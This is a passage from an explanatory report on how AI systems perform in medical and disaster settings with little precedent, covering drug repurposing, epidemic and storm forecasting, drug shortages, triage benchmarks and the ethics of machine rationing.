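3. The scientists rejected the cancer drugs among the six because of their serious side effects.
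4. They chose baricitinib, a pill for rheumatoid arthritis, because a normal dose should be enough to block AAK1. The drug also calms inflammation.

BenevolentAI later called the method "expert-augmented", which is fair because the software searched a huge literature quickly, but people framed the question and made the final choice.

Three large trials then tested baricitinib in hospital patients. In an American-led trial of 1,033 patients, those who received baricitinib with the antiviral remdesivir recovered in a median of seven days, compared with eight for remdesivir alone. In a trial of 1,525 patients, baricitinib did not significantly reduce progression to more intensive breathing support or death, the main outcome, but 8% of patients on the drug died within 28 days, compared with 13% of those without it. The largest test, with 8,156 patients, was part of RECOVERY, a British trial that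 assigned treatments at random. In that test, 12.4% of patients on baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 13.6% of those without it, or about one death fewer for every 80 people treated.

The suggestion was good, although the reason for it may have been partly wrong. The trials measured recovery and death, not whether blocking AAK1 kept the virus out of patients' cells. Other anti-inflammatory drugs also reduced deaths from severe COVID-19, so the drug's effect on inflammation is a more likely explanation. The scientists had mentioned this effect too, but their search began with AAK1.

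Other computer-generated suggestions were less successful. In early 2020, a Korean and American team used a deep-learning model to predict which existing antivirals would bind to one of the virus's enzymes. It ranked atazanavir, an HIV drug, first and remdesivir second. Atazanavir never became a standard treatment. Remdesivir helped some patients recover sooner, but it disrupts a different enzyme. Ritonavir, another HIV drug, ranked fourth, and the RECOVERY trial later found no benefit from a combination of lopinavir and ritonavir.

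Judging these methods requires counting the failures as well. Suppose 200 teams each propose one existing drug, and each drug has a 1% chance of working. On average, two will work even if none of the methods is better than chance, and those two will get most of the publicity. Baricitinib is good evidence that a machine-assisted search can find a useful drug within weeks, but it doesn't show how often such searches succeed.

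### What doctors chose while they waited for trials

Doctors treating the first patients faced the same lack of evidence. Many turned to hydroxychloroquine, a drug for malaria and autoimmune disease that had blocked the virus in laboratory cells. In March 2020, a French team reported that the virus cleared faster in 20 patients who took it than in 16 who didn't. The team had left out six other treated patients, including three who went to intensive care and one who died. The journal retracted the paper in 2024.

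Hydroxychloroquine use spread quickly anyway. In a study of 1,376 COVID-19 patients at a large New York hospital in spring 2020, 59% received the drug. The RECOVERY trial then compared 1,561 patients on hydroxychloroquine with 3,155 on usual care and found no benefit.

Early WHO guidance advised against routine steroids for COVID-19, because studies of influenza and two related coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS, had suggested that steroids might slow recovery or cause harm. Applying evidence from similar diseases was sensible, but it gave the wrong answer for severely ill patients. Results from the RECOVERY trial, announced in June 2020, showed that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths. Among patients on ventilators, 29.3% of those who received it died, compared with 41.4% of those who didn't. It gave no benefit to patients who didn't need oxygen, and may have harmed them.

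The table gives the overall RECOVERY results for four drugs.

| Drug | Main reason for trying it | Deaths within 28 days with the drug | Deaths with usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine | Blocked the virus in laboratory cells | 27.0% | 25.0% |
| Lopinavir–ritonavir | Treats HIV, and doctors had tried it for SARS | 23.1% | 22.4% |
| Dexamethasone | Calms inflammation | 22.9% | 25.7% |
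| Baricitinib | Machine-assisted literature search | 12.4% | 13.6% |

These figures allow comparisons within a row but not between rows, because RECOVERY tested the drugs at different times. Nearly all the patients in the baricitinib comparison were already receiving a steroid, so baricitinib's benefit was beyond what the steroid provided.

Software and doctors each chose at least one drug that worked and one that failed, so the table doesn't show that software chose better. It mattered more whether doctors prescribed an unproven drug as routine care or enrolled patients in a trial. Before the trials, hydroxychloroquine and baricitinib both had a plausible mechanism and some laboratory support, so neither a chemist nor a ranking algorithm could have reliably predicted which would work.

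### Forecasting an epidemic

An epidemic forecast lets a hospital prepare beds and staff before patients arrive. It is most useful just before cases start to rise or fall, when extending the recent trend gives the wrong answer.

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, tried to estimate current flu levels from web searches. Google's researchers compared 50 million common search terms with official records of doctor visits for flu-like illness, and kept the 45 terms that tracked those visits best. The model then used the share of searches containing these terms to estimate the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. With 50 million candidates and only about 1,150 official data points to match, some terms would fit well just because they were popular in winter.

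In the spring of 2009, a new H1N1 flu virus caused a pandemic outside the normal flu season, and Google Flu Trends badly underestimated its first wave. People's searches also differed from those in an ordinary winter. Google revised the model that autumn, but from August 2011 the new version overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub combined weekly forecasts from dozens of research teams, and the combined forecasts were usually more accurate than any single team's. A later evaluation covered about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases from August 2020 to December 2021. Most models did better than a simple baseline, but they did worst when cases were changing quickly, which is when hospitals most needed reliable warnings. A 95% prediction interval should contain the true number 95% of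 the time, but as the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves grew, the models' intervals contained it less than half the time.

Du, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Real-time Pandemic Forecasting Using Large Language Models*, tried to improve on this by giving an LLM information that is hard to use in ordinary forecasting models. For each US state and week, their system, PandemicLLM, receives a prompt of about 300 words describing the population, the health system, vaccination, recent hospital admissions, changes in public health rules and what scientists know about the latest variant. They further trained Llama 2, an LLM from Meta, to choose one of five trends for admissions one week and three weeks ahead, from "substantial decrease" to "substantial increase".

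LLMs handle long series of numbers poorly, so a separate neural network converts the history of admissions into a form the LLM can use. This improved accuracy by 17% to 24%. Du and colleagues trained the system on data from January 2021 onwards and tested it on 16 weeks from September 2022. They report that it did better than existing models and its more confident predictions were more often right. The journal version, *Advancing real-time infectious disease forecasting using large language models* (2025), extends the test to 19 months.

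*Human Mobility in Epidemic Modeling* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that PandemicLLM was evaluated on accuracy and on the *ranked probability score*, which penalises a forecast more the further it is from the truth. If hospital admissions increase substantially, a forecast that was certain of a moderate increase gets a penalty of 1, while one that was certain of a substantial decrease gets 4. The second forecast would also do much more harm to a hospital that had closed beds because of it.

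The most relevant result for new diseases comes from Du and colleagues, who improved their forecasts without any retraining by adding descriptions of a new variant to the prompt. This is an advantage over a conventional model, which would need new data or new equations. But the variants were all branches of Omicron, and the training data already covered more than a year and a half of COVID-19. The result therefore shows transfer between closely related forms of one virus and leaves open whether an LLM could have forecast the first wave in March 2020. The 16-week test also contained fewer independent trials than its 800 state-weeks suggest, since the same variants and winter affected every state.

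Gong, Zheng and Gu (2025) reported similar gains in *EpiLLM*, which combined case counts with data on people's movements and beat existing forecasting methods on COVID-19 data. *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants* (2026) gives each region its own LLM agent, which fits a model of disease transmission to local data and simulates what might happen next. The agents then exchange information and agree on how much to restrict travel between regions.

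The researchers tested the agents on US data from April to December 2020. This is a sensible way to try out the design, but it may partly test memory, because an LLM built years later has probably learned from text describing how the pandemic developed and which policies people came to regret. A fairer test would use an epidemic that began after the LLM's knowledge cut-off. PandemicLLM largely avoided this problem because the main training data for Llama 2 ended in September 2022, around when the 16-week test began.

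### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather researchers can exclude certain storms from an AI model's training data more easily than medical researchers can remove a disease from everything a system has learned. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the clearest tests of extrapolation in AI. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the records. Hospitals in the path of such a storm need an accurate forecast to decide whether to evacuate.

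Sun and colleagues used FourCastNet, an AI model that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses that prediction to forecast the next six. It contains no physics equations and learns only from past weather, in this case from 1979 to 2015. The researchers trained it on several versions of this record, five times per version from different random starting points, so that one unusual run wouldn't determine the result. They then tested it on 20 Category 5 storms, the strongest category, from 2018 to 2023.

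| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Full record | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A quarter removed at random, strong storms kept | About the same |
| Category 3–5 tropical storms removed worldwide | Much too weak |
| Category 3–5 tropical storms removed from one ocean region | In between |

The second row controls for the amount of data. Removing the strong storms cut the data by a quarter, but the random cut did not cause a similar failure, so the failure must have come from the lack of strong storms.

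Forecasts of Hurricane Lee, whose winds strengthened by 140 km/h in a day in 2023, show this failure. Nearly all the forecasts from the full model reached Category 5, about a day late. The model trained without strong tropical storms predicted that Lee would weaken and then slowly recover, with a central pressure barely lower than the lowest tropical value in its training data. When it started from a storm already stronger than any in that data, it predicted that the storm would weaken towards the values it was trained on. It gave no sign that anything was wrong, so an official relying on it would have prepared for a moderate storm.

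The training data without strong tropical storms still contained storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these didn't help, probably because different physical processes drive them. Strong tropical storms from another ocean did help. A model trained without the strong storms of the western Pacific still predicted that storms there would intensify, and for three of 13 it did about as well as a model trained on all the data. Known storms helped the model predict new ones when they shared the same underlying physics, but similar pressure alone wasn't enough. Likewise, data on an old infection may not help a model predict a new one just because both cause fever.

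The usual test scores didn't reveal the problem, because all the versions did about equally well on global weather and weaker storms, and even the storm tracks they predicted were similar. A medical classifier with an excellent average score could likewise fail on a disease absent from its training data.

Sun and colleagues tested only one model, from an earlier generation. They expect other AI weather models to share the weakness because those models learn in a similar way, but they call this speculation. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models on 178 tropical cyclones. For 41 storms from 2025, Google's FGN forecast the storm's position better than the leading physics-based system about 90% of the time. But FGN and another model, GenCast, still underestimated peak winds, while the physics-based system came closer.

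These results are encouraging for forecasting real storms, but they don't contradict those of Sun and colleagues. Chalumeau and colleagues tested rare events rather than unprecedented ones, because the models' training data included strong storms. Their position score also counts only the simulations in which the storm appeared. FGN also produced the storm more often, in 79% of its simulations compared with 66% for the physics-based system, but the researchers did not check how often the models predicted storms that never formed.

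A storm of ordinary strength can also be hard to predict if it behaves in a rare way. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, an AI model from China, predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall but did worse on sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023. A familiar kind of storm that takes an unusual course is more like an atypical patient than a new disease.

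One possible remedy is to create the missing examples. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) start from a real storm and use a weather model to find small changes in the initial conditions that would have made it much more dangerous. They turned Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, into a storm that turned west like Hurricane Sandy in 2012 but had a lower central pressure. One use they suggest for such storms is as training data. The artificial storms are only as realistic as the weather model that produces them, and the study doesn't show that training on them improves forecasts.

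Physicists have good equations for the atmosphere, so they can simulate a storm that nobody has seen and check whether it obeys known laws. Medicine has no comparable equations for what an unknown virus will do to a human body. In January 2020, researchers could have invented records for thousands of COVID-19 patients based on SARS, but a model trained on them would have learned any wrong assumptions the researchers had made.

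### LLMs and outbreaks after the cut-off

An LLM can draw on a broader range of precedents than a risk score or an X-ray classifier. Its training data includes descriptions of many epidemics, so it can suggest isolating a patient with an unexplained pneumonia even if the disease has no name yet. But the Boston emergency patients and the patients in the OncoRounds cases all had known diseases, so those tests don't show how well LLMs would perform in the first weeks of a new disease.

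Changes in medical advice provide some indirect evidence. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, collected 512 questions whose accepted answers had changed between one systematic review and a later one. All eight LLMs they tested tended to rely on outdated knowledge. One likely reason is that the older answer appears in more of the training text because it has been around longer. A model could therefore repeat old advice even when the new advice appeared before its training cut-off date. For advice issued after that date, it needs an outside source of information.

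A search tool can provide that help if someone has written down the relevant facts. Variant descriptions improved PandemicLLM's forecasts, which suggests that an LLM can make good use of new text. But its developers took those descriptions from authoritative reports and fitted them into a fixed prompt, whereas a doctor's search tool has to find its own sources and assess their reliability.

This would have been difficult in early 2020. A search on 6 January would have found a WHO notice about 44 patients with pneumonia of unknown cause in Wuhan. The notice could have prompted a doctor to ask about recent travel, but it also included the Chinese investigators' mistaken view that there was no evidence of significant spread between people.

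By the end of January 2020, a search would have found a report in *The Lancet* on the first 41 hospital patients with COVID-19, 98% of whom had a fever. A doctor might reasonably have concluded that a patient without a fever was very unlikely to have the disease. A month later, a study of 1,099 patients found that only 44% had a fever when they arrived at hospital. The early count was accurate, but investigators had been looking for people with fever. A hospital that isolated only feverish patients would have missed about 56 in every 100 infected arrivals, rather than the two or so it would have expected from the early report.

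More sources might not have corrected the mistake. If ten articles all cite the same 41 patients, a search tool may return ten apparently independent confirmations of one small study. The tool would need to trace each claim to its original data and count the patients only once.

Relying on respected journals isn't enough either. On 22 May 2020, *The Lancet* published an analysis of about 96,000 patients that linked hydroxychloroquine to a higher risk of death. WHO paused its trial of the drug three days later. Outside researchers found problems with the data, the company that supplied the data refused an independent audit, and the paper was retracted on 4 June. For those two weeks, a tool that ranked studies by size and journal would have placed this one near the top.

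Doctors made the same mistakes, so a fair test would give doctors and LLMs the same documents and compare their answers. Researchers could save what was publicly available on each day of an outbreak, add a few false reports to see who relied on them, and then ask doctors and models what to do for a series of patients. Some models would answer without the documents. The researchers could score the answers against what people learned later.

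COVID-19 would be a poor choice for this test because current models' training data already covers how the pandemic unfolded. The 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo would work for models with a 2025 cut-off, but Ebola is a known disease with an extensive literature, so the outbreak would mainly test whether a model finds and uses recent news. To test an LLM on a new disease, researchers would have to prepare the method in advance and start saving documents on the day of the first report.

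## Substituting and rationing when medicines run out

In a drug shortage, doctors usually know what disease the patient has and which drug they would normally give, but the pharmacy doesn't have enough of it. Much more of the necessary knowledge has already been published than in the first weeks of a new disease. But an AI system may not have the pharmacy's stock count, and without it, the system's advice can be wrong even when it agrees with every textbook.

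### How scarcity changes the right decision

Take the earlier patient with a fever and a 30% chance of a bacterial infection. Treatment, which gains 4 units if the patient is infected and costs 1 if not, was worth giving above a 20% chance. Now suppose the antibiotic is running out, and each dose used also costs another patient 1 unit. With p as the chance of infection, treatment is worthwhile only if

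4p − (1 − p) − 1 > 0, which means p > 40%.

Treating the feverish patient now yields −0.5 units, so it is right to withhold the drug. An LLM that recommends standard care without knowing the stock would be wrong about every patient between 20% and 40%, and right about the rest.

The 1-unit penalty for using a dose depends on who else needs the drug. If the dose would otherwise go to someone with a 40% chance of infection, that person's expected gain is 4 × 0.4 − 0.6, or 1 unit. If the next person in line has an 80% chance, their expected gain is 3 units, and the threshold for everyone else rises to 80%.

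Suppose there is also a plentiful substitute that gives an infected patient 3 units of benefit instead of 4, with the same side effects. The scarce drug is then better by only p units on average, where p is the patient's probability of infection, so its advantage can't exceed 1 unit. If giving it to one patient means another loses 1 unit of benefit, perhaps because the other is allergic to the substitute, then patients who can take the substitute should get it, even when they are very likely to be infected.

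### Six decisions

A shortage requires six decisions, which the table lists in roughly the order they arise. An LLM may have learned much of the middle column in training, but it has the facts in the last column only if somebody types them in or connects it to the hospital's systems.

| Decision | Published knowledge | Local facts |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the stock | How long each product keeps | What every ward holds, and what will arrive |
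| Conserve it | Which routine uses are unnecessary | Which habits and order forms use the most |
| Find a substitute | Which drugs treat the same condition | Whether the substitute is in stock |
| Adjust the dose | Safe doses and intervals | Available vial sizes, the patient's latest tests |
| Decide who goes without | Who benefits most | Who is waiting, and which rationing rules apply |
| Watch for errors | Known mix-ups between products | Labels, pump settings and staff training |

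Hospital staff struggle with the local facts too. *The unreliability of estimated release dates in hospital drug shortage management* (Chicoine and Griffin, 2025) describes a large American hospital system where pharmacists check inventory software, look through the stock by hand, and then have to guess when more will come. Chicoine and Griffin compared manufacturers' estimated release dates with 197 actual deliveries and found the dates inaccurate and prone to unpredictable changes. The dates also don't show how much the hospital will get. If a delivery comes later than promised, staff have to improvise at the last minute, and if it comes early, they have disrupted patients' care unnecessarily.

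The rules for substitution are partly legal. *Predicting drug shortages using pharmacy data and machine learning* (Pall, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) explains that a pharmacist in Canada can replace a drug with an interchangeable one without asking the doctor, but needs the doctor's authorization to use a different medicine from the same therapeutic class. A rule-based algorithm can find close substitutes without an LLM. *Medicine Shortages* presents one from the Italian region of Liguria that ranks equivalent products and alternatives with a different strength, form or route.

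A substitute can also harm people other than the patient. According to *Antibiotic Shortages*, pharmacists and doctors may have to use broader-spectrum antibiotics, which encourage resistance in more kinds of bacteria. Unfamiliar products also cause mistakes. In a Lebanese survey, *Perceptions, attitudes and experiences of hospital pharmacists working in the private sector*, 77.7% of pharmacists reported possible medication errors with alternatives, though the survey recorded their impressions and did not count actual errors.

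### Intravenous fluids after Hurricane Helene

In late September 2024, Hurricane Helene damaged a Baxter factory in North Carolina that made about 60% of America's intravenous fluids. Baxter rationed its shipments according to each hospital's past orders and medical need, and the FDA temporarily allowed imports. *The impact on healthcare facilities of the 2024 IV fluids shortage* cites a survey in which 54% of healthcare providers had ten days' supply or less, and 17% were starting to cancel elective procedures.

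*Resource management and clinical outcomes during a national intravenous fluid shortage* (Johnson, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes the response at the University of Utah Hospital, which began on 1 October. On 7 October, the hospital's drug committee approved measures from national guidelines that Utah staff had helped to write. Staff were to give fluids by mouth where appropriate, stop running a drip just to keep a vein open, and review each patient's need at every shift change. By the next day, the hospital had reviewed its electronic order forms to remove preselected fluids, and had created an alert for doctors who ordered fluids for a patient with an oral diet or at a very slow rate. The maternity team cut its standard rate from 125 to 50 ml an hour, and on 18 October the infection-control team extended the time a bag could hang to 96 hours.

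An LLM could probably have suggested many of these measures, because by Utah's count this was the tenth severe fluid shortage since 2001. Other details depended on the hospital's own experience. For instance, the alert was too broad, and seven weeks later the hospital changed it to exclude intensive-care patients and some standard treatments, including the one for a diabetic emergency.

After adjustment for differences between patients, use fell by 36%, from 5.5 bags per admission to 3.5. Part of that drop came from shorter stays (4.9 days, down from 5.5), and use per day fell by about 30%. Deaths and transfers to intensive care didn't change significantly, but the odds of acute kidney injury rose by about 10%. The study compared three months before the shortage with three months after it began and had no comparison hospital, so other changes may have contributed.

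Some of the intravenous fluid given before the shortage was probably unnecessary. Emergency departments often start a drip by reflex, even for mildly ill patients, according to *A Systems-based Emergency Department Intervention to Conserve Intravenous Fluids*. A model trained on records from that time would learn this habit as normal care.

The same advice didn't work everywhere. *Post-hurricane fluid conservation measures fail to reduce IV fluid use* compared fluid use in several children's intensive care units in the month before and the month after they introduced conservation guidelines. Use didn't fall, perhaps because less of the fluid given to critically ill children was unnecessary. At the University of Florida, pharmacists asked doctors to keep intravenous fluids for emergencies, such as when a patient was unstable or couldn't tolerate oral rehydration. *Returning to the Basics*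 describes two patients there with serious metabolic problems whose doctors turned to oral rehydration, but two cases can't show how often that is safe.

### Platinum chemotherapy since 2023

The FDA announced a shortage of the cancer drug cisplatin in February 2023 and of the closely related drug carboplatin in April. National cancer societies then recommended alternatives and priorities, and hospitals put patients with curable cancers first.

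*Carboplatin & Cisplatin Shortage Survey Results* (2023), a late-May survey of 27 American cancer centres by the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, found that 93% were short of carboplatin and 70% were short of cisplatin. Of the 25 centres that answered a question about current carboplatin patients, 64% could still treat all of them with the intended dose and schedule. One centre commented that moving patients from carboplatin to cisplatin had worsened its cisplatin shortage. Widespread use of the same LLM could make that problem worse, because if thousands of doctors ask it what to use instead of carboplatin and all get the same sensible answer, the substitute may run out too.

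The shortage affected patients less than many doctors had feared. Raeke (2024), in *Generic platinum chemotherapy shortages did not increase deaths*, reports on a study of 11,797 adults with advanced cancer who started treatment during the shortage or in the year before it. Use of platinum drugs fell by 2.7% overall and by 15.1% at the peak in June 2023, but mortality did not differ between the two groups after a median follow-up of 7.6 months.

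The headline is slightly too strong, because only 137 fewer patients than expected received a platinum drug. If going without it had raised each one's risk of death by 20 percentage points, about 27 more of them would have died, and a comparison of overall death rates among several thousand patients could easily miss that difference. The study also didn't assess the side effects or cost of the alternatives.

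Carboplatin supplies have since recovered and run short again. NCCN's *Drug Shortage Follow-Up Survey Results* (2023) found that 72% of centres had a shortage. That share fell to 11% by June 2024, according to AJMC (2024). *Cancer drug shortages show no signs of easing* (epocrates, 2026) reports that it was back at 71% in September 2026, when 94% of centres were also short of another cancer drug, ifosfamide. An LLM whose training data ended in 2025 may have learned that the carboplatin shortage was nearly over. A doctor who relied on that in September 2026 would have planned treatment around a drug that most of these centres were short of.

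### Predicting a shortage

Early warning of a shortage would give a hospital time to conserve stock. Pall and colleagues used sales data from 22 pharmacies in Ontario and a national record of past shortages to predict, a month ahead, whether a drug would have no shortage or a low, medium or high one. Their models predicted the right category 69% of the time. Because most drugs aren't in shortage in most months, many of those predictions could have been right by chance. The reported kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.44, which implies that chance alone would have given about 45% accuracy. The models identified 59% of the shortages likely to affect patients most.

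In *Drug shortage in South Korea*, Roe, Ko and colleagues (2026) used 1,054 reported cases to try to predict how long a shortage would last. Their model chose the correct duration category out of five 62% of the time, compared with about 37% for always guessing the most common category, permanent suspension. But it recognised only 3% of the shortages that ended within a month, or about one of the roughly 30 in the test set. A hospital using it would often ration for much longer than it needed to. The team also built separate models to identify the causes of shortages. The model for regulatory problems was 95% accurate, but its other scores are consistent with it never identifying a regulatory problem.

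Simple warnings can also help predict shortages. In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, drugs that manufacturers or others had flagged for possible supply problems were nearly five times as likely to go into shortage as unflagged drugs, according to CIDRAP's *US drugs with noted supply-chain risks*.

A warning can also cause the shortage it predicts if buyers respond by hoarding. *ShortageSim* (Cui, Jiang et al., 2025) simulates this with LLM agents playing the FDA, drug manufacturers and hospital buyers. Each agent saw only part of the market, so a manufacturer couldn't tell whether its orders had risen because a rival's factory had failed or because hospitals were stockpiling. Early warnings led the simulated buyers to stockpile more and made shortages harder to resolve.

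The abstract of *ShortageSim* reports a reduction of up to 84% in "resolution lag", meaning that the simulated shortages ended closer to the real dates than in a simpler simulation. The figure does not measure any effect on real shortages. The LLM agents' hoarding may also partly imitate the many accounts of panic buying in their training data. Still, anyone who sends shortage predictions to thousands of pharmacies should check what the pharmacies then order.

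### What LLMs have been asked about medicines

Most tests of how LLMs handle medicines involve prescriptions for drugs that are presumably in stock. These tests are relevant to two of the six decisions, adjusting the dose and watching for errors.

Three studies tested LLMs on medication tasks, but none of the tasks involved choosing a treatment because the usual one had run out. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, pharmacists from two hospitals looked for 91 prescribing errors in 40 invented cases, once with an LLM's help and once without. An expert panel had agreed on the answers beforehand. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* (Huang, Sun and Liu, 2026) tested five LLMs on 100 prescriptions from a Chinese competition for pharmacists, which had official answers. *Can large language models assist with pediatric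 dosing accuracy?* (Levin, Orkaby and colleagues, 2025) compared three LLMs with 101 nurses on nine questions about children's doses.

Older results suggest why that would be harder than a recall question. In *Evaluating accuracy and reproducibility of large language model performance* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 scored 87% on questions about recalling drug facts but 67% on questions about applying them. Web search raised the share of harmful drug combinations that GPT-4o identified from 54.7% to 69.2%, but it lowered the model's typical score from 100% to 40% when two drugs didn't interact. In a shortage, a false warning could rule out the only available substitute. Both models are several generations old, so the exact figures probably no longer apply.

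No published study appears to have tested an LLM during an actual medicine shortage. *Clinical and Operational Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Pharmacy*, a review of real-world uses, discusses AI for shortages as part of its future outlook.

A useful study could begin on the day a hospital declares a shortage. Researchers would put the pharmacists' real questions to an LLM twice, once with only the patient's details and once with the hospital's stock, expected deliveries and waiting patients added. Experienced pharmacists would answer the same questions. Reviewers would then grade all the answers without knowing who wrote them, checking whether the hospital could supply the recommended drug, whether the dose was safe, and whether a patient with a greater need would have gone without. Comparing the LLM's two sets of answers would show how much of its error came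 from missing local facts. The hospital could also track errors and how long its stock lasted, and compare the LLM with a fixed rule like Utah's alert.

### Clinics that are always short

The best field evidence on AI and scarce medicines comes from Sierra Leone and doesn't involve an LLM. The country gives free medicines to pregnant women and young children, but clinics receive deliveries only once a quarter. About 42% of clinics' requests went unfilled, often while other clinics had more than they could use.

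Suppose one clinic needs 100 packs of a medicine, another needs 40, and the warehouse has 120. If each gets 60, the first is 40 short and the second has 20 left over. Better forecasts could cut the unmet need from 40 packs to 20 without buying more stock.

*Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (Chung, Bayoh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that forecasts each clinic's demand from past use, then calculates the allocation of medicines with the smallest expected shortfall. No clinic had more than 37 months of data for any product, so the system learns from all the clinics together. Where records are poor, it moves the forecast towards an estimate based on the local population. It also gives extra weight in training to clinics that are likely to run short, because a forecasting error matters less at a clinic with plenty of stock.

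In 2023, the government used the system in five randomly selected districts out of 16. Patients there received an estimated 19% more of the allocated products than they would have otherwise. The system then went nationwide, at a server cost of $30 a month. The result is impressive, but it covers only one quarter in five districts and measures medicines received, not health. The five districts also shared the stock left after the government had set aside supplies for the other 11, so the estimate would be too high if that remainder was unusually large.

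Success in a chronic shortage is weak evidence that a system will handle a sudden one. In Sierra Leone, the system's training data include shortages, and it gets new data and another attempt every quarter. A hospital that had always had enough IV fluid before Hurricane Helene would have had no rationing records to train a system on.

When scarcity is chronic, records can mislead a model because they show what patients received, not what they needed. If a clinic ran out of a medicine in March, its recorded use for that month is low, and a model that treats use as need would allocate it less the next year. This matters in rich countries too. More than 64% of the drugs now in shortage in the United States have been unavailable for over three years, as Eglovitch reports in *USP* (2026).

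### Sorting casualties

After a bombing or an earthquake, the scarce resource may be surgeons or ambulances. Rescuers often use START, a set of quick rules for sorting casualties into four groups: people with minor injuries, people who can wait, people who need immediate care (within the hour), and people who are dead or unlikely to survive. *TRIAGE* (2024) tests whether LLMs assign written descriptions of casualties to the right group. In one description, a man has a neck wound, poor circulation and trouble following simple commands, so he needs immediate care. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) varies the wording of the instructions, which can show whether phrasing affects a model's choice.

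These tests have one fixed answer per casualty, so they can show whether a model knows the categories, but not whether it can ration. In the threshold example, the instructions define the last group partly by the "level of available care", so a badly burned man might belong in it when there are two medics for 50 casualties, but not when there are 20 medics. *A Comparative Analysis* uses the scenario of a bomb at a football stadium but doesn't specify how many ambulances or operating theatres are available.

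Missing data make it harder to sort patients. *LLM-Assisted Emergency Triage Benchmark* (Sebastian, Tobden and Solaiman, 2025) used emergency-department records to predict which patients would die or need intensive care, with either full hospital data or only what rescuers might have in the field. It reports a gap in performance between the two. The patients weren't disaster casualties, however, and those most likely to deteriorate may not be those who would benefit most from the last bed. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025) describes a system that took part in field trials for the DARPA Triage Challenge, a contest run by the US military's research agency. A Bayesian network links injuries and signs by probabilities, so it can still estimate a casualty's condition when some observations are missing.

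Another DARPA programme, In the Moment, deals with choices that experts disagree about. Kitware's *When Resources Are Limited and Stakes Are High* (2026) describes the company's work on the first phase, under an $11.5 million contract. Its LLM-based system rates each possible action against a set of human "decision-making attributes", then recommends one and gives reasons that a person can challenge. Kitware's account includes no test results.

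*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) tested whether models such as Llama 2 follow instructions to be highly averse to risk, or the opposite, when deciding whom to treat. In one scenario, six wounded soldiers reach a field hospital, where the doctor can treat three and has to leave the others to an inexperienced assistant. The score measures how often a model's choices match the values it was given, so a high score doesn't mean that more of the soldiers would live.

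### The dispute over machine rationing

*Crisis standards of care* are rules that a state or hospital adopts for when it can't give everyone normal treatment. Idaho activated them statewide in September 2021, when COVID-19 patients filled its hospitals. These rules already rank patients by a formula or a list of priorities, which raises the question of whether software should do the ranking.

Supporters argue that software is fast, doesn't get tired and can apply the same rule to a patient who arrives at 4 a.m. as to one who arrives at noon. It can also spare a nurse from choosing between two people she has just met. These are real advantages, but a fixed formula already has most of them. An LLM may be less consistent than a formula if its answer changes with the wording of the notes.

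Consistency also doesn't settle which rule to apply. Suppose two patients need the last ventilator. One is 30 and has a 50% chance of surviving with it, and the other is 70 and has a 70% chance. A rule that saves the most lives favours the older patient. A rule that saves the most years of life favours the younger one, who would gain about 25 years on average (a 50% chance of 50 more years) against about 10 (a 70% chance of 15). A lottery gives both the same chance of getting the ventilator. More medical data can make the survival estimates more accurate but can't determine which rule to use. In the Moment matches a model to a trusted doctor's values, but someone still has to choose the doctor.

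The inputs can be unfair even when people agree on the rule. A widely used American algorithm selected patients for extra help by predicting their future healthcare costs. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues estimated in 2019 that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. An algorithm's bias affects patients at every hospital that uses it, not just one doctor's patients. But Obermeyer's team could measure the bias and propose a correction, which is much harder to do for thousands of private bedside judgements.

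Accountability is the hardest objection to answer. Kitware's criteria for using AI in healthcare include a human who can always override the system and a record of how it reached each recommendation. In Sierra Leone, planners could change any allocation, but their final allocations overlapped 89% to 100% with the system's. The planners may have agreed with the system or stopped checking it closely, and the overlap alone doesn't show which. They had time to review each quarter's plan before finalizing it. A medic with 40 casualties and one ambulance may have only seconds for each recommendation, so the right to override the system would offer much less protection.

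## Improvising when no procedure applies

Even in a severe shortage, a pharmacist usually has a list of substitutes, and a medic at a bombing has the START triage protocol. But sometimes no list or protocol fits the situation, or the one that fits requires equipment nobody has. Whoever is there then has to improvise, which means devising and carrying out a workable response with what is at hand.

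### What improvising involves

Karl Weick, an American organisational psychologist, compared improvisation to jazz, in which musicians rework material they already know in response to ideas that arise as they play. His best-known case is the Mann Gulch fire in Montana in 1949. As a grass fire overtook a crew of firefighters, their foreman, Wagner Dodge, lit a second fire ahead of him and lay down in the burnt patch, where the main fire had nothing left to burn. He called to his men to join him, but none did, and 13 of them died. Dodge later said he had never heard of the method before he improvised it, although people on the Great Plains had long used it against grass fires.

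The sociologists James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf studied New York's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and distinguished between improvisations that reproduce a lost capacity, adapt an existing one or create something new. The attacks destroyed the city's emergency operations centre, and officials reproduced it on a pier within days. Boat crews carried several hundred thousand people off Manhattan with no plan for such an evacuation. David Mendonça, who studied the same response, writes that people need to improvise when no planned procedure fits or when the one that fits can't be carried out.

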